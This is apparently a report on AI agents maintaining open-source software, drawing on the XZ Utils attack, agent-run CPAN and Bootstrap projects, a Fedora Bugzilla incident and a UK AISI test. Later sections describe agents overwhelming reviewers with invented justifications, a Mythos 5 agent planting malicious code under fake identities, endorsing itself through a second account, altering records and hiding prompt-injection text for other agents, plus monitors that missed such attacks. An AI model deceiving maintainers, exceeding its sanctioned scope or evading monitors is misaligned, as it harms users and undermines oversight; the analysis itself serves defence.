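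By contrast, Thornton, also cited there, found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. Both findings can be true, because the test had only 100 samples and could have missed a modest effect, and a code comment is a different kind of influence from an author's good name. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests built from 150 records of past vulnerabilities, comes closer to the XZ case. The attacker leaves the code in plain view and tries to change what the reviewer expects its purpose to be, sometimes by citing approval from an invented expert.

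An AI maintainer can also be shielded from a contributor's reputation in a way no human can, because its operator can hide the contributor's name. Collin could not forget who had been helping him for two years. According to *Trusting the Tool*, a study called ALIBI found that removing unverifiable comments protected AI reviewers better than telling them to be distrustful. Removing names should also work, at least when the agent is judging code. It can't help the agent decide whether to appoint a maintainer, because that requires judging the applicant's record.

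A group that agrees can sway models, as it can sway people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) takes its human baseline from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants gave in to a unanimous wrong majority in about 32% of the critical trials. The review of herding research cites a study by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models conformed to wrong answers from their peers, though larger models were more independent. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that making a model more resistant to wrong peers generally made it less likely to accept correct ones. Letting models reason first improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of correct ones on questions the models could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on two other tests, one of them a test of factual recall.

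That last result suggests that Kumar and Ens would have had a harder time persuading an AI that a faulty patch was correct than that the project needed a new maintainer. An agent can test a patch, but it would have to judge whether "the community desires more" largely from what people tell it, and a handful of invented people can supply most of that evidence. An agent could search for the correspondents' history in seconds and might have found, as Krebs did, that many had none. But a convincing history is becoming easier to fake now that an agent can write it.

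Finally, neither package had an effective second reviewer. XZ Utils had two maintainers, but one was the attacker and the other trusted the attacker. Even Collin's direct involvement was not a reliable check. Cox lists a harmful change committed under Collin's name in February 2024. He thinks Collin probably overlooked a subtle error in it, although someone may have forged the name.

Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much, though it would be cheap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of over 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to code review, where the reviewer often has just two choices, but it suggests that models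 share blind spots. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one malicious change in ten. Both would miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but one in ten if they always made the same mistakes.

### The case that an AI would have been safer

There is a strong argument that an AI maintainer would have protected users better than Tarr or Collin did. It would have had no backlog for an attacker to exploit, and it could have read every file, including those that humans skip. In both attacks, the package that users downloaded contained code that a reader of the ordinary source code would not have seen. The XZ Utils release included an extra piece of code, and flatmap-stream had malicious code in the compressed copy of the program but not in the readable one. Tarr suggested a tool that would rebuild every dependency from its source and compare it with the published package, byte for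 byte. Few volunteers would do that by hand for each release, but an agent could do it routinely.

An agent might even have noticed the files that hid the XZ backdoor. The project had long kept test data that no human could read, and a note explained that many of the files had been made by hand and had no source code beyond the files themselves. This gave Jia Tan a good place to hide the backdoor. But Freund found that version 5.6.0 did not use the new files in any test. An agent that asked what each new file was for would have had grounds to refuse them without understanding their contents. AI tools have since found many real faults in curl, so a current model might well have caught the XZ backdoor before release.

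This argument is convincing for changes that reach the agent while it still controls the project, but weaker for what happens afterwards. flatmap-stream contained no malicious code when right9ctrl added it, so the agent would have had to inspect every later version too, or refuse automatic updates. Jia Tan was publishing XZ Utils releases from March 2023. A careful agent in Collin's place would have protected users only if it had kept checking a trusted colleague's work for another year and had kept the power to block it.

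Jia Tan put more than two years of effort into one project, with no guarantee of success. If the same model maintained many packages, an attacker who found a description or a set of invented supporters that worked on one could try it on all of them. An AI might be harder than a human to fool in any single attempt and still expose more users when an attack succeeded.

Somebody also has to hold the accounts through which an agent publishes. An operator who loses interest can give those accounts away without the agent having any say. Tarr gave up about 340 packages at once. An operator paying every month for agents to maintain that many packages would have good reason to welcome a stranger's offer to take the packages over.

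## CPAN, Bootstrap and HeadlessTracker: maintenance already done by agents

There is no public record of anyone running agents on 340 packages, but several people have handed much of the upkeep of their projects to agents and published the results. In most of these projects, the agent proposes changes and a person merges them. In one small project, the agent runs everything, according to the agent's own account. Nearly all the figures come from the operators or the agent itself, so they are probably biased in favor of these arrangements.

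### 575 changes to Perl modules in three weeks

CPAN is the registry from which Perl programmers download packages. Todd Rinaldo maintains a number of them, and on March 17, 2026, he installed a bot called koan on his personal account for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Over the next three weeks, he merged 575 pull requests across 20 repositories and published 58 releases of 17 packages, as he recounts in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*. XML-Parser was the busiest, with 95 pull requests and eight releases.

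Koan kept a queue of tasks, tracked the account's usage limits and kept working while Rinaldo slept. It wrote fixes and extended the automatic tests to more systems. When it suspected a security flaw, it had to supply a test that reproduced the problem. It could not merge anything. Rinaldo says he reviewed every pull request himself, asked for explanations where they were missing and rejected approaches he thought were wrong. By his account, the work fixed old memory leaks, security holes that nobody had looked for, and bugs that users reported years earlier.

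The Linux distribution Gentoo's page for *dev-perl/XML-Parser* gives some outside support for the security fixes. It lists multiple vulnerabilities in versions before 2.51, a version within Rinaldo's series of releases.

Some of the releases also broke things. CPAN Testers, a group of volunteers who try out new releases on many combinations of Perl version and operating system, reported these failures:

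| Package | Failures in an earlier release | Failures after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| IPC-Run | 103 | 0 |
| YAML-Syck | 52 | 0 |
| Net-Ident | 25 | 0 |
| IO-Stty | 20 | 0 |
| IO-Tty | 18 | 1 |
| XML-Parser | 11 | 0 |

IPC-Run's failures were gone within five days. In YAML-Syck, a different fault caused 86 failures two versions after the first fix. Rinaldo regards the failures as useful because they revealed systems that the projects' own tests never covered. He has a point, but the faulty versions were ordinary releases, so users could install them before the volunteers reported anything.

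The most serious known mistake was a change to XML-Parser that caused outages in other people's software. Neither the bot nor the reviewer had recognised in time that this software depended on the old behaviour. Rinaldo reverted the change, then added tests and documented why the old behaviour exists.

Critics doubted that anyone could review so much so quickly. One commenter linked to two changes to XML-Parser as examples of what a person approves at 190 pull requests a week. Rinaldo replied that he remembered both decisions and still thought them justified, although one had broken downstream software. He was merging about 27 pull requests a day, weekends included, and reviewing them would take nine hours a day at the twenty minutes that Dominic Tarr needed to think through each change to event-stream. Rinaldo can't have given each of koan's changes that much thought, though many were probably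 small and he may well have looked at all of them.

Another commenter suggested publishing trial versions first, so that the volunteers could find failures before ordinary users did. Rinaldo answered that the problems had been in other people's packages that depend on his, and that CPAN Testers does not cover those. A reader replied that some volunteers do test them, and asked what harm a trial version could do. It would delay a release by a few days, which seems minor for a package that had waited years for the same fixes.

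A third worry was that a model that had learned in training to regard some dangerous pattern as harmless would never propose a fix for it, and a reviewer who read only the proposed changes would not notice the omission.

Rinaldo says that Gentoo's packagers nearly banned his modules because they assumed he was publishing unchecked AI code. He calls this a double standard, since Perl projects routinely accept patches from strangers. But a maintainer who reviews a stranger's patch usually did not ask for it and has no stake in it, whereas Rinaldo was judging the work of a bot he had set up himself. Similarly, a contributor to Perl's core distribution writes in *the BSDs in the AI Age* that the wave of AI-written pull requests in March came "from within".

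His repositories now include an *AI POLICY* that makes the human maintainers responsible for every line they ship. Its main principle is "AI assists. Humans decide." In a follow-up, *AI Contributions to CPAN* (2026), he treats copyright as the newer problem, because a model may reproduce code that the contributor has no right to license, and reading the change and running the tests will not reveal this.

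### Bootstrap, one question at a time

Julien Déramond ran into the same limit. Claude once opened about 80 pull requests for him in eight days, and reviewing them was the slow part. So since October 3, 2026, he has organised work on his repositories around his own attention, which he calls "the scarce resource".

Déramond talks to a single Claude session, the conductor, which plans the work, hands out tasks and spreads a weekly usage budget over the week, but never writes code. Other agents each work on one task in the background, using one of four Claude models depending on the task's difficulty. Every agent must first read a rules file of about 460 lines, which covers where it may work, what it may write on GitHub, how to describe a change and how to ask a question. Déramond considers this the most important file in the system and edits it more than any other.

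The agents use a program of about 3,200 lines to record their tasks, progress and questions in a small database. If the conductor's session ends, a new session reads the database and continues the work.

Suppose an agent working on the invented package tidydate can't tell whether to keep supporting an old date format. It records the question with the background, the options and its recommendation. The conductor later puts it to the maintainer, who can answer from his phone while the other agents keep working. Déramond also caps how much may wait for him in each repository, so a fast agent can't overwhelm him.

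For Bootstrap, the agents have analysed every open report and pull request and prepared a fix wherever one seemed necessary. They put the results in a repository that Déramond shares with Mark Otto, Bootstrap's co-creator, and post nothing publicly unless a maintainer decides to. This is sensible for a project with so many users, because a poor analysis wastes the time of two people who know the code instead of misleading the people who filed reports.

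The weak point is the agent's question. Déramond wants each question explained well enough that he can answer "without opening anything", so he relies on the agent's description of the problem. If the agent has misunderstood the problem or left out an option, he is unlikely to notice at that stage. He still reviews and merges the pull requests himself, so he could catch the error then, provided he reads the code as skeptically as he would a stranger's.

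### How much a human gate protects

Dan Holloran's system needs even less of his time. Five times a day, a small computer starts a Claude session that works through his repositories, fixing failed tests, dealing with reports and building features he asked for the night before. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes two checks that happen before he sees a pull request. The agent must run the project's tests, then send its change to a separate model that sees only the change, not the reasoning behind it. The agent keeps correcting the change until that model finds nothing wrong.

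The agents use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but cannot approve or merge them. One run in November opened 36, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If he took four hours, he spent about seven minutes on each.

His agents run without asking permission for individual commands, so text written by outsiders is the main danger. In *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (2026), he explains that a filter hides comments by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. When work begins with an outsider's report, a script checks that the resulting change does not modify the build, dependency or deployment files. He acknowledges that these controls can stop a misled agent but not a hijacked one, because all the agents share one user account on the computer and can read everything that account can read.

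For months, Holloran was also logged in to GitHub as himself on that machine, so a hijacked agent might have been able to act under his name, even though its own account had no right to merge. Requiring human approval for merges works only if the agent can't use the human's login.

Balter relies on a simpler rule for his WordPress plugin, which is to read every line that changes. Agents made 478 of the plugin's 756 commits (recorded changes) between January and early November 2026, or about three every two days. He could plausibly read them all at that rate. He also has help from Neil James, a volunteer who made another 138 commits and has known the code since 2017. Rinaldo had much the same rule, but he was applying it to at least fifteen times as many changes a day.

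### HeadlessTracker, where the agent claims to be in charge

HeadlessTracker lets an AI assistant read a user's cryptocurrency holdings across several exchanges and wallets, but not trade them. A person posting as Lloyd says in *How I built a headless crypto portfolio tracker with MCP* that he built it. In late May 2026, the agent Hex reported that it had received sole ownership of the project. The project is tiny, and the public knows about its management only from Hex's own posts, which a person could have edited or written.

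According to Hex, it corrected the package's links on its first day and published version 1.0.0 on npm on the second. If this is accurate, an agent was changing and publishing the code without review. But Hex owned little of the project. The code is in a GitHub account called tamasPetki, which the registry entry *headless-tracker MCP server* also names as the owner, and Lloyd's installation instructions point there too.

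Hex's posts also mention an "owner", who insisted on a notice that the tool does not give financial advice before anything else went public. Somebody else was clearly deciding what Hex could access. When Hex later built a web page, it waited two days for an access token to the hosting service, which never came, so it used GitHub's free hosting instead.

Hex needed a token that let it publish to npm without a second login factor. Once npm's restriction on such tokens takes effect, the project will need either a human at the publishing step or an automated workflow.

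The package had 133 downloads in its first four days and no bug reports. Hex wondered at the time whether this meant that it worked or that nobody had complained. On June 3 Hex reported that the program had never started for most people. Hex had been developing it with Bun, a less common program for running JavaScript than Node, and the package crashed on its first line for anyone who had only Node. None of the project's 317 automated tests tried the package as a new user would install it.

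Hex deserves some credit for finding and admitting this fault. It rewrote the part that failed and tested the published package on a system without Bun. But an agent that judged its work by passing tests and a lack of complaints would have been satisfied with a program that did not run. This is roughly what happened for about a week.

Later in June, Hex tested whether an AI assistant would choose the right function when a user asked how much of their money was in stablecoins. It chose the wrong one 60% of the time. After Hex rewrote the functions' descriptions, the assistant chose correctly for all six of Hex's test questions, up from three. The existing tests had again missed the problem.

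The last post in Hex's feed is from June 22. A later description in Claude Marketplaces' *Headless Tracker* mentions 428 tests and support for six services instead of five, and still says no human is in the development loop. The project had three stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. People run the tool directly rather than building it into other software, so a bad release would affect only its few users. This makes it a reasonable place to try out an agent in charge, but not much of a guide to what would happen at XML-Parser.

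### The case for AI maintenance

The best argument for these agents is that many of the packages would otherwise get no maintenance. Balter made seven commits to his plugin in 2023 and four in 2024, and it once went 14 months without a release. More than 2,000 sites use it, including the intranet of the UK Ministry of Justice. Both 2024 releases went out on the day a developer at the ministry asked for one. Balter thinks projects die when catching up is harder than ignoring them, and agents made catching up much easier.

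Agents can save maintainers a lot of time. Rinaldo estimates that koan's three weeks of work would have taken a lone maintainer most of a year. Jorge Castro, who co-founded the group behind the Linux desktop Bluefin, says work that used to take him six months now takes six hours. Agents also do jobs that maintainers tend to put off, such as extending the tests, and this work helps whoever maintains the package next.

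When a package has a known vulnerability and no fix, a mistake by the agent need not do users much harm. If the agent's fix breaks something, users can go back to the old version and be no worse off than before.

The argument is weaker for a package that already works. Users of a neglected package with no serious faults get no surprises, whereas an agent looking for improvements may change something they rely on, as happened with XML-Parser. Koan adds to this risk because it is designed partly to make good use of the credits in a subscription. The number of changes it proposes will then depend on how much capacity the operator has paid for as well as on what the packages need. An agent maintaining a neglected package should probably stick to fixing reported faults and keeping the package working with new versions of other software.

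The successful projects have not needed less human work either. Castro expects anyone who copies him to be "busier by a lot". Biberovic (2026), in *You will be busier by a lot*, reports that Bluefin merges 1,600 pull requests a month and has about 300 waiting on any day. Five agents and two humans review each one before it reaches Castro. He says a project trying this without a review process will fail. The good results at Bluefin, CPAN and Balter's plugin all come from maintainers who had the time and interest to supervise the agents, and an abandoned package has no such maintainer.

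### Who can stop the agent, and who pays

Jason Brooks, who manages a team in Red Hat's open-source programme office, points out that a person always starts the agent. "Somebody is always paying the token bill," he says in RedMonk's video of that name (2026). Tokens are the units by which suppliers charge for AI use.

That person can usually stop the agent as well. Rinaldo can remove koan from his account, Holloran can switch off the computer, and whoever controls the tamasPetki account can revoke Hex's publishing token. Downstream users can't stop the agent, but they can stay on an old version or complain to the registry, which may take over a package, as npm eventually did with event-stream.

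The bills so far have been small. Rinaldo's plan cost $100 a month, and he thinks a $20 plan would have done the same work more slowly. The roughly $11,000 that libxml2 had received by mid-2025 would pay for koan for nine years. Castro says his whole group of projects costs about $60 a month, mostly for the computers that run the tests, but other people donate much of the AI use. If they stopped, he would have to find the money or do less. He believes a project like Bluefin could do its reviews and similar work on local models for under $150 a month, though he advises against saving money on security.

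At these prices, finding the money is less of a problem than finding somebody who will keep paying attention. If tidydate's operator loses interest and the bank card expires, the agent stops and the package is abandoned, perhaps without any announcement. If the card keeps working, the outcome depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Pull requests would pile up under Holloran's rules without the changes reaching users, while an agent with an arrangement like Hex's would keep publishing releases with nobody watching.

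The second outcome is harder for downstream users to detect. An agent would answer every report, so a survey that looks for ignored reports, as *Weekend at Bernie's* did, would classify tidydate as well-maintained.

A new operator would also need the agent's records. Hex keeps its decisions and a daily log in the public repository, where a successor could read them. Déramond's conductor works from a private repository, so his co-maintainers would need him to share it. Holloran's agents have written 98 notes about things that went wrong, and some correct mistakes in earlier notes. A successor who received only some of the notes might get the mistakes without the corrections.

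### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Rinaldo, Déramond and Holloran all use Claude. If Anthropic raised its prices, suspended accounts or withdrew a model, otherwise unrelated packages would be affected on the same day. When a human maintainer leaves, it usually affects only the packages that person maintained.

The tools around the model can disappear too. In November 2026 the makers of Conductor, a product for running several agents at once and unrelated to Déramond's conductor, announced that they were joining Meta. According to GitKraken's *Conductor is joining Meta. What that means if you run parallel agents* (2026), users had two weeks to leave its cloud service. GitKraken sells developer tools and has an interest in attracting those users. An attentive operator could probably move in two weeks, but if the operator had stopped reading email, the agent would stop running.

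Replacing a model may cause more trouble than withdrawing it because nothing visibly stops. Hex warns that when a supplier upgrades a model, the same instructions can produce different choices while every test still passes. Suppose tidydate's agent has always refused to change how the package writes years before 1900, because a museum's catalogue relies on the current format. A new model could treat that format as a bug and merge a correction, even though the agent's name, accounts and written instructions haven't changed.

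Hex's remedy for its own tool is to record which function the model chose for each test question and compare the choices after every change. Before switching a maintainer to a new model, an operator could similarly give the new model a set of old pull requests, including several that the project had rejected for good reasons, and review every case where its decision differed from the old model's. This would catch the museum's problem only if the set included the earlier refusal, and somebody would still have to judge which model was right.

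That is easier in a project with a second person who knows the code. When Balter gradually stopped working on his plugin, Neil James kept it going. Déramond shares the Bootstrap work with Otto, but HeadlessTracker is a "solo team", according to its own description.

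## Fedora and the UK AI Security Institute test: agents that pressed maintainers to accept code

Koan and Holloran's agents worked for the same people who reviewed their code. In two incidents in 2026, agents sent code to maintainers who had not asked for it and did not know a machine was writing to them. The first happened in the spring at Fedora, the Linux distribution. The second began in July as a British government security test and ended with an agent trying to get malicious code into a stranger's project.

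### An old account with new habits

On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor and copied in the project's developers and testers. He had noticed that an AI agent, apparently unsupervised, was using the contributor's account in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker. In the message, which is archived on Fedora's mailing list, he began kindly and then listed the damage the agent had done.

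The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account, although its owner did not seem to maintain any of the affected packages and so could not fix them in Fedora. It had closed some reports as soon as the original project had a fix, before Fedora's users could get it. It had dismissed others as not being bugs, sometimes with a comment that more or less repeated the user's own description. In one case it confidently blamed the computer's firmware and told the user to install a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic.

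None of this changed any code, but it made the tracker less reliable. An assigned bug looks as if someone is working on it, and a closed one no longer appears among the open bugs.

The account looked respectable. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) that its owner had used Bugzilla since at least 2016 and taken part in discussions since at least 2018, though never as one of the more active contributors. Many of the people who pressed for a new maintainer at XZ Utils had no history anywhere online, which later aroused suspicion, but this account would have passed a check for such a history.

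### A fix that fixed nothing

The most serious item on Williamson's list concerned Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. A user's installation had failed with a memory error. A setting for the kernel, the core of the operating system, was supposed to fix this, and the agent submitted a patch that made Anaconda preserve the setting. LWN could see no connection between the patch and the bug. Eric Sandeen looked into the patch on the mailing list and could not tell where the claim that it avoided a crash had come from, unless the model had invented it.

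Someone on the Anaconda team objected, and according to Williamson, the agent replied with machine-written justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, described the exchange more mildly in another message on Fedora's list. He said the team had spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what looked like an eager newcomer. The replies seemed odd after a while but remained plausible, and the newcomer neither argued nor ignored questions. The two accounts are compatible, because a reviewer who gets a courteous, plausible answer to every objection will eventually run out of objections or time.

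The user had already tried the suggested remedy and got a different error instead of a working system (harryfrecker, 2026, *Installation of the system failed*). Williamson later told the user that the remedy was an AI hallucination. The user eventually solved the problem by changing the laptop's security settings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | The account changes a bug's severity and priority for no obvious reason |
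| May 12 | It takes over a bug for the first time, and suspicious activity becomes regular |
| May 21 | The user reports that installation still fails with the suggested setting |
| May 26 | Anaconda 45.5 comes out with two of the account's pull requests |
| May 27 | Williamson raises the alarm |
| May 28 | Kolman confirms that the team has removed the patch from the source code |

The first date is slightly uncertain, because Williamson also mentions April 27 in the message as the start of the activity. Kolman gave the release date when another developer asked whether the patch had reached users. He suggested withdrawing the build and making a new one the next day.

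Few ordinary users are likely to have run version 45.5. It was probably meant for the next edition of Fedora, since the user with the failing laptop was installing Fedora 44 with Anaconda 44.30. The direct harm was therefore small. But an incorrect change from a suspicious account had passed human review and gone into a release, and it was discovered only because Williamson was looking through the account's other activity.

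### Who was behind the account

The contributor replied the same day, saying that someone had stolen his credentials and that the AI system was not his. He said he had regained access to his accounts and gave the name of his official GitHub account. Williamson noticed that this account was an hour old and that the contributor's recent emails did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson suspected that an AI had written the recent emails too, or helped to write them.

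Williamson thought the contributor might be telling the truth or might have been running the agent all along, or that the person answering might be an attacker who still controlled the contributor's email. Williamson did not feel qualified to choose between these explanations, and LWN still called the motive a mystery in June.

Kevin Fenzi, a Fedora administrator, removed the account from all its groups, which should stop it from reassigning or closing other people's bugs. Williamson reviewed everything the account had done in Bugzilla that year and found nothing "outright *malicious*". He also traced related pull requests to two GitHub accounts and warned the other projects that had received them. One of these projects helps LXQt desktop users change system settings with administrator rights. GitHub no longer shows the name of the account that submitted the Anaconda patch, which makes it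 hard to reconstruct everything the account did there.

Kolman pointed out that preparation for an attack like the one on XZ Utils could look just the same, though he did not claim that this was one. A well-meaning owner with a badly supervised agent would have left much the same record. The Anaconda team had to deal with the incorrect patch whatever the motive.

Fedora already had a policy that holds human contributors responsible for their AI contributions. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* notes that such a rule can't work when somebody else is using the contributor's account. The rule also offers little protection when nobody can identify the contributor.

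### A second login factor

Fedora's most concrete response was to tighten its own logins. In *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, gotmax23 proposed requiring a second login factor for "provenpackagers", experienced members with unusually broad access to Fedora's packages. A quick count showed that 59 of the 114 had not set one up. The steering committee approved the rule and gave existing members until September 22 to comply. *Two-factor authentication required for provenpackager members*, published by Fedora, strongly recommends a second factor for everyone else. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, recalled on the mailing list that Fedora had last discussed requiring a second factor after the XZ attack two years earlier, and had settled for recommending it.

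The rule is sensible but would probably not have prevented this incident. Fabio Valentini pointed out in the same discussion that the agent had acted in Bugzilla and on GitHub, whose accounts are separate from Fedora's. He was not sure whether Bugzilla's ordinary login supported a second factor. If the contributor was running the agent himself, a second factor would have made no difference.

Two-factor authentication would also protect an AI maintainer less than a human one. Simo Sorce complained in the discussion that some people keep their password and their second factor in the same program, which largely defeats the purpose. An agent that logs in without human help needs access to both, so anyone who takes over its computer may get both.

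### A security test that reached real developers

Nobody knows what the Fedora agent was for. In the British case, the operator, the task and the model are all on record.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models attempted a security exercise on simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of those runs went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

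About one in five of Mythos's 43 runs contained such an action, compared with one of Sol's 35. These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages with accounts and materials for others to reuse, and later agents found them.

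The most serious actions came from one Mythos agent, which spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a public project. It had found the project while searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise, because the project's name happened to match a keyword. It wrongly concluded that the project was part of the exercise and that code planted there would eventually run on a machine it was supposed to break into. Neither of the two developers it targeted had anything to do with the test.

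The agent submitted a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in the same pull request. It looked up the maintainers and wrote to them under invented identities. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and altered the earlier record to look harmless. It then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". Willison reproduces part of AISI's technical report, INC-2026-07-28-01, in which a summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it timed this endorsement to look independent. The fake personas at XZ Utils may have served the same purpose, but the evidence there is circumstantial.

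The maintainer refused the change. The Hacker News reports that it would have compromised anyone working on the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers. AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

AISI was less prepared than this outcome suggests. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. They found it through general network monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. A volunteer who runs a maintenance agent at home is unlikely to have either network monitoring or a security team.

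### How much the test conditions explain

AISI lists several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and actions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise as intended. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and its analysis so far has produced mixed results.

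Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this setup attacked real targets. He has a point about the hacking, since the agents' task was to break into computers. The deception is harder to explain this way. The exercise did not call for lying to a maintainer, and AISI says agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The missing classifiers may also be a weaker excuse for Mythos than for Sol. AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that the model's internal guardrails held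 it back from more extensive hacking.

A separate incident offers some evidence of what the model may have understood. In an assessment of four other security tests that reached real systems, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

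Anthropic initially accepted this explanation, then tested it. Researchers restarted the model from points in the record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let it continue. This makes it harder to excuse the British case as a simple misunderstanding, though the two tests differed and Anthropic has not yet assessed the British one.

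The British case looks worse in one respect, because AISI found attempts to hide evidence and coordinate with other agents, while Anthropic found neither in its own four incidents. Newer models may do better. In a simulation based on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a clear improvement, but 30% is still far too often for an agent that publishes software. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

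There has been little independent scrutiny so far. AISI said in August that it was working out the scope of an outside review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR does not appear to have published one by early December. Anthropic has its own agreement with METR, but it covers only the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the British incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

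### Pressure from outside

The Fedora agent wore down a maintainer just by continuing to reply. It made no threats, invented no supporters and, as far as anyone knows, had no plan. Persistence of this kind used to take about as much of the contributor's time as the maintainer's, which limited how many projects one person could press at once. An agent can write another justification in seconds, but the maintainer still has to read it.

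One agent can also approach many more projects. The security company Socket reported that an agent called Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in two weeks. At twenty minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 34 hours. The projects' maintainers have to do that work, and a sole maintainer has nobody to share it with.

The Context (2026), in a commentary on the Fedora case, quotes a maintainer, alx.manpages, who says his own ban works because "contributions stay at a level where I have time to talk at length." If so, limiting the volume of contributions may protect a project better than restricting who or what may contribute. Curl, for example, caps each contributor at two open pull requests, but anyone with several accounts can get around the cap, and the agent in AISI's test used two accounts.

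Williamson's suggestions to the supposed owner of the Fedora agent apply equally to a maintainer's own agent. He asked that the agent not assign bugs, change their status or make confident recommendations without review by someone who knew the subject, and that unreviewed machine-written explanations carry a label. These rules would have prevented most of the trouble in Bugzilla, but they depend on having a knowledgeable reviewer.

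### Deception by the agent itself

AISI's case is also relevant to how an AI maintainer might behave when nobody is attacking it. AISI had given the agent a legitimate but difficult task, and the agent began to deceive people to complete it, even though no outsider had hijacked it or poisoned its instructions.

Maintenance involves difficult goals too. Suppose tidydate's operator tells the agent to have a release ready by Friday with every test passing. One test fails because of a fault in another package, whose maintainer rejects the agent's proposed fix. The agent could report that it can't meet the deadline. It could also argue until the other maintainer gives in, invent a user who needs the fix, or delete the failing test and describe the deletion as tidying up. There is no evidence that current agents would often use these tactics during ordinary maintenance, and Anthropic considers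 the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely outside tasks that call for a cyberattack. But an operator who checked only the easy things, that the tests pass and the release is published, would not notice the tactics.

The agent in AISI's test had to deceive people because it couldn't merge the code itself, as a sole maintainer could. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI without needing anyone's approval, and 15 systems installed it. On GitHub, the same model needed a maintainer's approval, and its attempt failed. The comparison is rough because the two attempts had different targets, but it suggests that much of the protection came from separating the right to propose a change from the right to publish it.

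Operators can also reduce an agent's incentive to deceive by giving it an acceptable way to fail. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. A maintenance agent should therefore be able to leave a bug open, miss a deadline or hand a problem to a person without being penalized. The operator would get somewhat less finished work and have to give some attention to what the agent leaves undone, when that attention may already be scarce.

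### An AI in the reviewer's place

Neither incident involved an AI maintainer, so any judgement about how one would have responded is inference.

An AI maintainer would probably have had a better chance than Fedora's human maintainers of rejecting the patch. It would not have grown tired of the replies, and it could have compared the patch with every related report. One report showed, five days before the release, that installation still failed with the suggested setting. A careful human could also have connected that report to the patch, but the Anaconda team marked it as a duplicate on the day of the release. However, an AI reviewer might treat each new justification as a reason to reconsider. Requiring new evidence before the agent reopens a decision, such as a test that fails without the patch and passes with it, would help.

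The UK test is less clear. A current model would have a good chance of spotting malicious code in a small pull request, especially code unrelated to the bug. But the attacking agent replaced its malicious code each time somebody exposed it, using three versions in all. If an AI reviewer caught nine attempts in ten and judged each one independently, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one of three got through. A reviewer that blocked the contributor after catching the first attempt would do much better, at least until the contributor returned under another name.

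According to the technical report that Willison quotes, the attacking agent also hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report and left a false notice telling other agents that its change already had approval. A human maintainer might not notice such messages, or might find them odd, but an AI maintainer would read them as part of its work. Prompt injection of this kind has succeeded against a real project's tools.

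An AI model may also fail to spot flaws in another model's reasoning. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught its incidents. One type, an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. Judging a pull request is a different task, but a contributor's explanation could mislead an AI reviewer in a similar way.

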